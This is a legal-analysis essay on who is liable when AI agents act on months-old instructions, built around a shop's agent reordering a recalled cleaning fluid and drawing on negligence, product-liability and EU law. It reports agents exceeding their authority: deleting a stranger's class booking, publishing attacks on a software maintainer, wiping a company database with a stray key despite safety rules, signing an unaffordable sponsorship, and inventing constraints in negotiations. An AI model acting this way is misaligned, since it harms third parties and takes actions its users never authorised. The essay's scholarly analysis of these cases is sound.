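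An AI agent could also make the defence harder to use. Suppose an executive tells an agent to "sell some shares when it seems sensible" and lets it read the company's email. That instruction is hardly a formula, and the agent deciding when to sell has the information the rule is meant to exclude. The executive could argue that the rule's condition applies only to another "person", and that software is not one. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would let any insider trade on secrets by giving them to a program.

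### Wrongs that require intention

Suppose the owner had also told an agent in January to advertise the fluid every month as safe to use around children. The agent repeats the claim in September, three months after the recall. Fraud generally requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or to be reckless about its truth. The owner believed the claim in January and had forgotten it by September, and software cannot commit fraud, so perhaps there was no fraud.

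The delay creates no such gap if the owner meant harm from the start. A person who sets a time bomb is guilty even if they are asleep when it explodes. Likewise, an owner who schedules an advertisement in January knowing it is false can be liable for fraud when it appears in September. The difficulty arises only when the instruction was innocent and later events made it harmful.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so rules based on intention could leave the people who use these programs free of liability. The law already deals with hidden or missing intentions in two ways. It can treat someone as having intended the foreseeable results of an act, or it can ignore their intentions and measure their conduct against that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin propose using both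 for AI generally. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and would hold the people who design, maintain and use it to a standard of reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin justify their view by pointing to the purpose of rules about intention. The US Supreme Court requires proof of a guilty state of mind before a state can punish someone for online threats, because people who fear being punished for an honest error may stay silent. But a program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They also think nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

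This would make the case of the September advertisement fairly simple. A court would ask whether the owner took reasonable care over a safety claim that an agent was repeating every month, and whether the vendor had designed the agent with reasonable safeguards. Neither could win merely by showing that nobody was thinking about the claim at the time.

Some statutes already work this way. The federal Consumer Product Safety Act forbids the sale of recalled consumer products and imposes civil penalties on those who break the rule "knowingly", which it defines to include what a reasonable person in the circumstances would have known. If the recall falls under the Act, the shop could face a penalty for reselling the bottles even though the owner had never heard of the recall. In December 2023, two senators proposed something similar for AI in finance, but their bill did not pass. According to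 Ayres and Balkin, it would have replaced the requirement of intention in securities cases with strict liability, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

Gervais and Nay call the view that AI cannot have intentions "metaphysical denial" and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. They argue that intention in law has never described what happens inside a mind, since courts infer it from behaviour and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. In their view, courts should therefore ask whether it is useful to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Relevant factors would include how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard the system is to explain, and where it is used.

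The two papers disagree less than it sounds. Ayres and Balkin would also attribute intentions to programs when the law requires intent, and both papers hold people liable, not software. They differ more on what counts as evidence. Gervais and Nay think the system's behaviour can help show purpose. They gave an AI agent a programming task 50 times while deliberately breaking its tools. It sometimes gave up but never switched to another goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and other constraints that nobody had given them.

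An agent's persistence in following an old instruction is poor evidence of what anyone wants now. If it overcomes every obstacle to buy a recalled fluid, that shows at most what the owner wanted in January. The experiments are better evidence of what deployers should expect. A business that had read them could hardly claim to be surprised that its agent kept following an instruction or bluffed a supplier.

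In criminal law, Gervais and Nay reject the idea that a machine can be guilty. They look instead for recklessness in the decision to deploy the system, meaning that someone consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk. They say that continuing to use a system without safeguards may become culpable as evidence of its behaviour accumulates, and that refusing to test it may count as wilful blindness. A deployment that was reasonable in January could therefore be reckless by September, even if neither the system nor the instruction had changed.

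Their insistence on actual awareness also exposes a weakness in Ayres and Balkin's proposal. If reasonable care replaces intention everywhere, a forgetful shop owner and a deliberate swindler break the same rule. That may be acceptable when the result is an order to pay compensation, but it is much harder to defend when the penalty is prison. Ayres and Balkin's own examples, defamation and copyright, are mostly about money.

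*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws. It focuses on acts that would be illegal if a human performed them. For fraud, someone must still decide what the imagined human knew. An agent designed to avoid fraud would need to check in September whether January's safety claim was still true.

### January, the summer, or September

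If only knowledge on 10 January counts, the recall is irrelevant, because it had not happened yet. The owner is innocent, and so is whoever set up the supplier's ordering system. This is the easiest rule to apply, since the court needs to examine only one date. It suits a narrow instruction that is supposed to ignore later news, such as an insider's trading plan. For a purchasing agent with no end date, it would let people use their ignorance in January as a defence for as long as the agent kept running.

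If knowledge gained during the interval also counts, as the majority held in Singapore, the court has to find out who heard of the recall between June and September. A supplier whose manager read the notice and left the system accepting orders for the fluid would be in a weak position. So would an owner who read it in July and did not stop the agent. This seems the fairest rule for deciding whether someone acted dishonestly, because it makes people answerable for what they actually learned while they could still act on it. But it favours people who don't open their mail. The rule on wilful blindness covers those who deliberately avoid finding out, but only a duty to revisit the instruction, which belongs to the law of negligence, would cover those who forgot about it.

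If the court asks what a reasonable person would have known on 15 September, the recall matters most. It had been public for three months, and a supplier of cleaning products would probably have recognised the order as a mistake. This test gives the owner the best chance of avoiding the $4,800 bill, but it would also apply to the shop when it put the bottles on its shelves. An owner who argues that any competent supplier would have known of the recall by September will find it hard to deny, when answering the injured customer, that a competent shop would have known too.

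## When the user or the deployer was careless

The injured customer took a bottle from a shelf and never dealt with the agent, its vendor or the supplier. Leaving aside any defect in the fluid, the customer's main claim against the shop would be for negligence. An analysis of an AI bill for the California Legislature (2025) quotes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". English law is similar. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that negligence often determines who bears accidental harm when no contract does.

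The customer must prove that the shop owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. The eight months between the instruction and the order affect each element differently.

### The duty of someone who isn't there

People generally owe reasonable care to anyone they could foreseeably injure, and a shop plainly owes it to customers who buy its chemicals. Someone who loses only money has a weaker claim, because courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship, such as adviser and client. The shop's own $4,800 loss is purely financial, so any claim against the vendor would depend mainly on their contract.

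The owner might object that nobody at the shop made a decision on 15 September. Judges dealt with a similar objection long ago in cases about spring guns, which are firearms rigged to fire when an intruder disturbs them. In the English case of Bird v Holbrook (1828), a man set a spring gun in his walled garden after thieves stole tulips from it, and he put up no warning. A nineteen-year-old climbed in by daylight to catch a neighbour's peahen, and the gun wounded him in the knee. The man who set the gun had to pay damages, even though he was not there when it fired.

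The American case of Katko v Briney has a clearer interval between setting a device and the harm it caused. On 11 June 1967, an Iowa couple wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse that intruders had repeatedly broken into. On 16 July, Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and jars, opened the door and was shot, losing part of his leg. In 1971, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of $30,000, and the five-week delay did not affect the couple's liability. The court reasoned that owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person, which in this case was to shoot someone for taking jars.

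The gardener and the couple wanted to hurt an intruder, whereas the shop owner wanted cleaning fluid. The judgments therefore show only that absence doesn't excuse someone who was otherwise at fault, and the customer would still have to prove that the shop owner was. But the gun resembles the owner's trigger in one respect. A guard in the garden would have seen a boy chasing a bird, while the gun responded only to the wire, much as the trigger responded only to the stock count.

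Under section 321 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, people also have a duty to act if they realise, or should realise, that something they did earlier has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm. They must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if they had no reason to see the risk at the time. The owner's instruction was harmless in January, but from June it was likely to bring a recalled chemical into the shop. The owner had a duty to act once a careful shopkeeper would have known this.

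### Careless in January, or careless since

A user can be careless in giving the instruction or in not reviewing it later. The owner's instruction named a product, a trigger and a spending limit, so it is hard to call reckless. It had no end date, which a lawyer could criticise, but many careful people set up repeat orders without one.

In an incident reported in August 2026, Andrew Bird, head of AI at the company Affinda, made a much vaguer request in Melbourne. He was fourth on the waiting list for a pilates class and asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could improve his position. Fintoni, in *Am I Responsible For My Irresponsible Ai Agent?*, recounts that the agent found a gap in the gym's booking system, deleted the booking of the person in first place and reported minutes later that Bird was third. It could not restore the booking. Bird shut the agent down and had it draft a report of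 the weakness for the gym's software provider.

The agent acted almost immediately after the user gave the instruction, so he had no real opportunity to reconsider. If he was careless, it was because he gave a loose request to an agent that could act on other people's bookings. Few people would have expected that result in early 2026, but each publicised incident makes it harder for the next user to say they didn't expect it.

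The operator's later conduct is more open to criticism in the case of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh maintains an open-source software project that did not accept AI-written code. After he turned the agent away, it published a blog post naming him and calling him a prejudiced gatekeeper. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the operator had given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, reply to comments and blog, and did not review the post.

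Someone claiming to be the operator came forward six days later and denied having directed any attack. The blog AI Weirdness reports that the operating instructions this person supplied were not obviously hostile, and that the agent had published many more angry posts in the meantime. The first post may have surprised the operator, but the later ones are harder to excuse, because the operator would have seen the problem by glancing at the agent's blog on any of those days. Even so, Shambaugh might not win a defamation claim, since insults and opinions are often lawful.

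How often a careful user should check on an agent depends on the risk and on how burdensome checking is. In United States v Carroll Towing (1947), the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless to omit a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand made the barge's owner bear part of the loss because someone should have been aboard during working hours.

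We can apply the formula to an old instruction using invented figures. Suppose each month brings a 0.5% chance of a recall or similar event that makes the fluid unsafe to buy, one such event in ten would lead to an injury, and an injury costs $50,000. The chance that the instruction has become dangerous after n months is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. After one month it is 0.5%, and the expected loss is $25. After eight months it is about 3.9%, and the expected loss is nearly $200. If checking takes $30 worth of the owner's time, it is clearly worth doing after eight months but not after one.

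Courts rarely calculate this way, because nobody knows the true figures. By the same reasoning, though, the longer it has been since anyone last looked, the stronger the case for looking again. The case is stronger still if the owner could have told the agent to search for recalls before each order for a few cents.

The shop might reply that other small shops don't check for recalls. Common practice is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A business that leaves purchases to an agent and has no way of receiving safety news is in a similar position.

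If the federal ban on selling recalled consumer products covers the fluid, the customer can prove carelessness more easily in the many American states that treat the breach of a safety statute as carelessness in itself. But those states generally excuse people who neither knew nor should have known the facts that made their conduct unlawful, so the shop's ignorance would again have to be reasonable three months after the recall.

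### Whether the carelessness caused the injury

The customer must show that the injury would not have happened if the shop had taken care. This is difficult if the complaint is about the January instruction. If the owner had limited it to six months, the agent would not have placed the September order, but the owner might have renewed the instruction or bought the same fluid without the agent. It is much easier if the complaint is that nobody checked the product before selling it, because a check in September would have kept the bottles off the shelf. The customer's lawyer would therefore have good reason to focus on the missing check rather than the instruction.

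Other people's acts during the interval may also have contributed. A later event normally relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability only if it was so extraordinary that holding the wrongdoer responsible would be unfair. Vendors routinely replace models, so the change in March is unlikely to relieve the shop of liability. The vendor may share the blame if the old model would have stopped at a recall notice and the new one ignored it. But that would be hard to prove once the old model was gone, and the shop's failure would remain a cause of the injury.

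Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Manufacturers recall products every week, and some cleaning fluids burn people. Specific events are harder to foresee further ahead. Nobody could have predicted in January that this manufacturer would recall this fluid in June, and a defendant can rely heavily on that if the claim concerns the instruction alone. But with each month it becomes more foreseeable that something relevant has changed, even though nobody can say in advance what.

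A similar dispute exists about AI generally. Yao discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when no one could have foreseen the particular failure. Yao accepts that this is enough to establish some duty of care, but thinks it doesn't help courts divide the blame among a user, a deployer and a developer.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that all three could escape liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was too general to count as causing the copying, and nobody else decided to do it. They want courts to treat a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, and its safety architecture in particular as evidence of how much care they took. In the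 shop's case, the lack of any recall check would count against whoever could have added one.

In most American states, a customer has two or three years to sue for personal injury, and that period normally starts at the injury or its discovery. An owner therefore cannot argue that a claim in April is too late because the instruction was fifteen months old.

### Why an agent is not like an employee

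If a human purchasing manager had carelessly bought the recalled fluid, the shop could be liable even if the owner had chosen and supervised the manager well. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. It seems natural to extend this rule to an AI agent that does the same job.

Vicarious liability passes on a liability that somebody else has incurred, which makes it difficult to apply to software. When a manager breaches a duty of care, the employer must pay. Software owes no duties, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, so it has no liability to pass on.

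The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that a panel of barristers and academics helped prepare, covers accidental harm of this kind. Fintoni describes it as treating agents much like human staff, whose employers remain responsible when they overstep. That is hard to reconcile with AI's lack of legal personality, which the law firm Ashurst highlights in its account of the January 2026 draft. A court could still hold the business responsible by finding that the business itself was careless.

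Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement also says more about duties that cannot be delegated. A hospital, for example, must ensure that its patients receive proper care, whoever provides it. If it gave part of that work to an agent, it would struggle to argue that the agent was not its employee. An ordinary shop's duty to its customers is usually less demanding, so the shop could not be held liable on this ground alone.

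In practice, the customer has to identify a person who was careless. That could be the owner, or whoever unpacked the September delivery and put the recalled bottles on the shelf. If the person who unpacked it was an employee and should have known about the recall, the shop is vicariously liable in the ordinary way. If the agent had the supplier ship straight to customers, no one at the shop would unpack the bottles, and there might be no employee in a position to notice that they had been recalled.

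Neither a dog nor software can commit a legal wrong, and the law deals with the dog's owner instead. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center build on this comparison to sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner, such as New York City's business-advice chatbot, is a Pomeranian, and a riskier one under human control is a pit bull. Systems without a responsible owner are foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high.

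The comparison doesn't depend on an employee having done something wrong. It also shows how ownership can become unclear over a long interval. The shop's agent has an obvious owner in January, but if the business closes and someone else keeps paying for the account by mistake, it may be unclear by September who is supposed to be looking after the agent.

### A business that offers the agent to its customers

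A deployer that offers an agent to the public can less easily blame the user. The best-known decision is Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the airline tried to blame its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's website said the reduction was not available after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

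In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

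The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. This decision is useful for old instructions because Moffatt had to prove so little. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal found the company careless without learning why the answer was wrong. If a chatbot keeps quoting a refund policy that the company withdrew months ago, a customer should likewise not have to find out who forgot to update it.

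On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich rejected a similar argument about checking when it held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google argued users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court instead treated the summaries as Google's "own statements". That reasoning makes the deployer answer directly for the text, without any comparison between the software and an employee.

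If a wholesaler offered the purchasing agent from the running example to 2,000 small shops, building in a recall check might cost it $20,000, or $10 a shop, which makes the precaution very cheap in Hand's formula. The wholesaler would learn from the first complaint about a recalled product that the other 1,999 shops were at risk, while the owner of a single shop might never hear of another case. Replacing the model in March would also be a separate decision by the wholesaler, and it would be careless not to test how the new model handles instructions that customers gave to the old one.

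The wholesaler could write terms that require each shop to review its own instructions. These terms would help the wholesaler in a dispute with a shop, but the injured customer never agreed to them. A court could hold both the wholesaler and the shop liable and divide the loss between them.

### Blaming the software

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, removes one defence to such claims. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section covers users as well as companies, so the shop owner could not argue in defence that the agent placed the September order by itself.

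The section leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The shop could still argue that the recall was unforeseeable or that the vendor was more to blame. The customer must still prove that the shop was careless, because the section creates no new duty.

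The boundary may be hard to apply. A defendant can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but can apparently still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and defendants will try to recast the first argument as the second. The most workable reading lets a defendant show what a careful person would have expected of this agent, but does not excuse the defendant merely because the agent chose its own steps. The statute changes little for the shop, because the agent did exactly what the owner had asked. It would matter more to an operator like the one in Shambaugh's case.

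Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he meant that when companies had claimed to have lost control of a system, the records later showed that it had been following instructions.

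The comparison suits the shop's order well, although it ignores the eight months between the instruction and the tool's action. It is less convincing when the agent disobeys. Brinsa describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds, despite written safety rules. The agent had found a digital key that allowed deletion in an unrelated file. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but somebody had earlier left a working key where the agent could find it. Leaving such access in place can be as careless as leaving an old instruction running.

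Brinsa notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law. They also don't mean that developers are always liable. In a 2024 dissent over Rytr, an AI writing service, Ferguson argued that a company offering a tool with lawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will misuse the tool. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but the injured customer cannot sue the shop under the FTC Act.

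The federal government is relying heavily on lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers them to new rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go out of control. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking law is poorly equipped for autonomous agents, partly because the main federal statute requires intentional access. Under such a statute, the person who lost a place in the pilates class would probably have to claim negligence instead, and few people would sue over one class.

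Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). No well-known judgment concerns an agent that carried out a user's instruction months after receiving it. Lawyers have to use cases about guns, barges and chatbots to predict how a court would rule.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a way to divide responsibility before such judgments exist, starting from how the person and the agent were working together when the harmful step occurred. If the person controlled every step, the agent was a tool and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the person set a goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client who hires a contractor for a result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the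 agent gave advice and a person acted on it, the closest comparison is a professional relying on a consultant.

The remaining possibility is that the agent drifted away from the task altogether. Employers are not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", an old legal term for abandoning work for some private purpose. Yao would likewise release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

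A court would examine the record of the interaction to tell these situations apart. It would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller goals connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent had done something high-risk without confirmation, such as an act that was irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders.

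Yao tests the scheme on four cases, the first of which involves a delay of one night. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao considers the goal authorised but not the sponsorship used to pursue it. The developer, tool provider or deployer may therefore be liable for letting the agent commit to it without a spending cap or confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to sign contracts.

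The other cases involve different failures:

- In Mata v Avianca, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would blame the lawyers mainly if the software had told them to verify its citations, but the developer might be liable if the software had presented them as genuine.
- In a scenario based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot gradually begins encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm. No instruction led there, so Yao treats it as a frolic and would make the developer strictly liable.
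- In Shambaugh's case, responsibility depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may still be mainly liable for letting it publish personal attacks without review.

Yao uses these cases to derive a standard of care for developers. A "Reasonable Agent" asks for confirmation before high-risk acts and shows users how certain its advice is and where it comes from. It checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and it keeps records that nobody can secretly alter. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode takes on more of the risk, but that doesn't excuse every harmful design.

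The contractor comparison is the weakest part of Yao's argument. Unlike a contractor, an AI agent can't be sued, so Yao has to transfer its liability to a developer or deployer that may know nothing about the job. The comparison also seems to make vague users less liable, because a user who says only "get me into Davos" controls less of the method than one who gives careful directions. Yao's exception for users who knowingly grant broad authority reduces this problem, but a court applying it would be asking how careless the user was, as it would in an ordinary negligence case.

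Yao recognises that long-running agents need more than one approval, since "a single permissions prompt at setup does little work". Even so, the scheme fits the September order badly, because it depends on finding the point at which the agent departed from its authorised task, and this agent never did. The order directly served the goal the owner had set. A confirmation rule might have stopped a $6,000 order, but this one was within the $5,000 limit the owner had approved in January.

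Checking the order against the user's goals might not have helped either. The owner's only stated goal was to keep at least 200 bottles in stock, and buying 400 more achieved it. Yao mentions permissions that users must renew, and a renewal request in August could have made the owner think about the fluid. But the standard binds developers and does not specify when a user has to look again without being asked. Whether the owner had to do so still depends on what a careful shopkeeper would have done between the recall in June and the sale of the bottles.

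## When the agent itself was defective

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It gives the customer in the running example the most direct claim against the companies that built the purchasing agent. The customer has to show that the agent was less safe than people had a right to expect, and much depends on which date a court uses to judge its safety. Unlike a kettle, which stays much the same after it leaves the factory, the agent ran on one model in January and another in September.

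The customer has an easier claim against the fluid's manufacturer, because the fluid is also a product, it caused the injury directly, and the manufacturer recalled it. A claim against the agent's vendor matters mainly if the fluid's manufacturer is insolvent or out of reach. The shop's liability as a seller depends on where it is. American courts have traditionally held every commercial seller of a defective product strictly liable, including retailers, although many states now protect a retailer that did nothing wrong. In the EU, a shop normally escapes this kind of liability if it names a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request.

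### Software becomes a product in the EU

The EU's new rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. They cover products that reach the market, or that a business first puts to use, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

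Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the new definition settles the question by naming software. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts, include AI systems and treat software the same whether the customer installs it or it runs on the vendor's servers. Information alone, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product.

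The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault. This would include a wholesaler that rebranded the purchasing agent for 2,000 small shops.

The company that makes the underlying model can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the customer can claim the full amount from either that company or the vendor. If the vendor switched model suppliers in March, a claim about events in September would concern the new supplier. That supplier could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions.

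A user can also be a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and if a product was never sold, the directive applies from its first commercial use. Januschewsky, who builds software tools with Claude Code, may therefore be too optimistic in reasoning that tools used only by their maker fall outside the law because they never reach the market. A shop that built its own purchasing agent could be liable as its manufacturer, but a shop that only types instructions into a vendor's agent would not be.

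The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. If OpenClaw's developers supply it that way, someone injured by an OpenClaw agent would have no claim against them under the directive. Yet agents like these, which run on their owners' machines, are the most likely to keep acting on a forgotten instruction. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is still liable for the software's defects. Supplying software in exchange for users' personal data also generally counts as commercial supply, so the exclusion would not apply.

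### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim for their losses, and only for certain kinds.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's injury and resulting loss of wages | Yes |
| The customer's clothes, ruined by the fluid | Yes |
| Files that an agent wrongly deletes | Yes, if the owner never uses them for work |
| The $4,800 that the shop paid | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
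| Shop fittings that the fluid damages | No, if only the business uses them |
| The defective agent itself | No |

Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. For property damage, the new rules drop a €500 deductible that applied under the old ones.

A laptop used both at home and at work is covered, but files used partly for work are not. A person in Summer Yue's position could therefore claim for deleted emails only if they were purely private. Even then, there might be no financial loss if a free backup existed.

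The most common harm from an outdated instruction is probably an unwanted purchase, and the directive offers no remedy for that. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position that customers bear the losses caused by their AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers disagree over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

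### How safe a purchasing agent should be

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, how it interacts with other products and any ability it has to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

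Foreseeable use includes some careless use. Recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. It is at least as predictable that users will forget a standing instruction, particularly when the vendor advertises that the agent works unattended. A vendor cannot make a dangerous product safe by adding warnings, so it would not be enough to tell shops in the terms of service to review their instructions every month. No contract can exclude the vendor's liability to the injured customer.

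The vendor's best argument is that people rely on the manufacturer to make a chemical safe, and expect purchasing software only to buy what they ask for. Ordinary inventory programs have reordered goods for decades without checking for recalls, and few people would call them defective. But those programs could not read a recall notice. If the agent ordered the fluid even though the notice was in an email account it monitored, the customer would have a fairly strong case against the vendor.

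The case is weaker if the agent never saw the notice. The customer would have to show that, by September, the public could expect a purchasing agent to search for recalls without being told. That expectation may grow as more products run such searches. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the vendor's adding a recall check in October would not by itself prove that the September version was defective.

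### Updates, including the ones that never came

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The vendor could therefore have blamed the March update. The new directive keeps this defence except for software under the manufacturer's control, including updates. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, whether or not it does so. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers keeps control until it shuts the product down.

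A court should therefore look at the agent as it was in September. If the vendor proved that the January version had stopped at every recall notice, that evidence would help the customer, since it would suggest that the new model introduced the defect.

The manufacturer also loses the defence if the defect consists of a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The recitals mostly concern security flaws that attackers could exploit, but the article's wording is broader. Suppose the vendor learned in July that the new model ignored recall notices but didn't fix the problem. The customer could argue that the agent was defective in September because the vendor hadn't corrected it. The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, so the customer would still have to prove that the agent was defective without the update.

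This rule does not apply when the owner fails to install an update. A hosted agent has no updates for the owner to install, but if the software ran on the shop's own computer and the owner had ignored every update since January, the vendor would have a much stronger defense.

Control also affects what the vendor needed to know. A manufacturer can escape liability if even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after launch, that includes knowledge that becomes available while it has control. The vendor would have to show that nobody could have discovered the problem by September, which is difficult if a simple test with a recall notice would have exposed it.

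### January's product or September's

The March replacement could also have turned the agent into a new product in law. The directive treats a product as new after a "substantial modification", and restarts the period within which people can claim. EU safety legislation may define what is substantial for a particular kind of product. Where it does not, the directive has its own test with two conditions:

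- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The change alters the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

The existing definitions probably don't cover the shop's agent, which leaves the directive's own test. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) discusses the definition in the EU's AI Act, under which a major unplanned change makes an AI system new and requires a fresh assessment. But that definition applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent that restocks shelves is very unlikely to be one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the general rules on consumer product safety probably don't cover standalone agents either, because lawmakers left standalone software out of the definition of a product. The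 EU's cybersecurity law for digital products has another definition, but the law may not cover an agent offered purely as a web service.

If the new model doesn't act on recall notices that the old one acted on, it has increased the risk. The other condition is harder to meet, because the agent's purpose is the same and vendors replace models so often that a competent risk assessment would have allowed for a replacement. The customer could reply that the vendor foresaw a new model but not the change in how the agent treated recalls. On balance, the replacement was probably not a substantial modification. Recital 39 suggests that a change in the product's risk profile is enough, but a recital cannot override the article.

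On the customer's claim about September, the vendor is liable for a defective update whether the update created a new product or changed the old one, because the vendor controlled the agent throughout. This distinction matters more for deciding when claims expire and which directive applies.

**When claims expire.** The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if nobody has been injured by then. The limit is 25 years for an injury that is slow to appear, such as a lung disease from breathing the fluid's fumes. Within those limits, an injured person must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The customer's claim in April is well within both periods.

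The ten-year limit could bar a claim over a much older instruction. Suppose a vendor launches an agent in January 2027 and replaces its model every spring, but never makes a substantial modification. Someone the agent injures in February 2037 has no claim against the vendor under the directive, even though the model is less than a year old, because ordinary updates do not restart the period. If a replacement in March 2030 had been a substantial modification, the person could have claimed until March 2040.

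**Which directive applies.** The 1985 directive still governs products marketed before 9 December 2026. Suppose the vendor launched its agent in autumn 2026 and the events in the running example happened in 2027. The old directive, with its uncertainty about software, would apply unless the March replacement created a new product. So the customer would argue that the replacement was a major change, and the vendor would call it routine. The transitional rule does not mention modified products, but the customer's argument follows from treating the modified agent as new.

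It is also not entirely clear when a hosted agent reaches the market. The directive defines this as the "first making available of a product", which works better for kettles, because each kettle has its own date of first supply, whereas thousands of shops may use a single copy of the agent. The date might be the day the vendor first opened the service to anyone, or the owner's subscription in January might count as a fresh supply.

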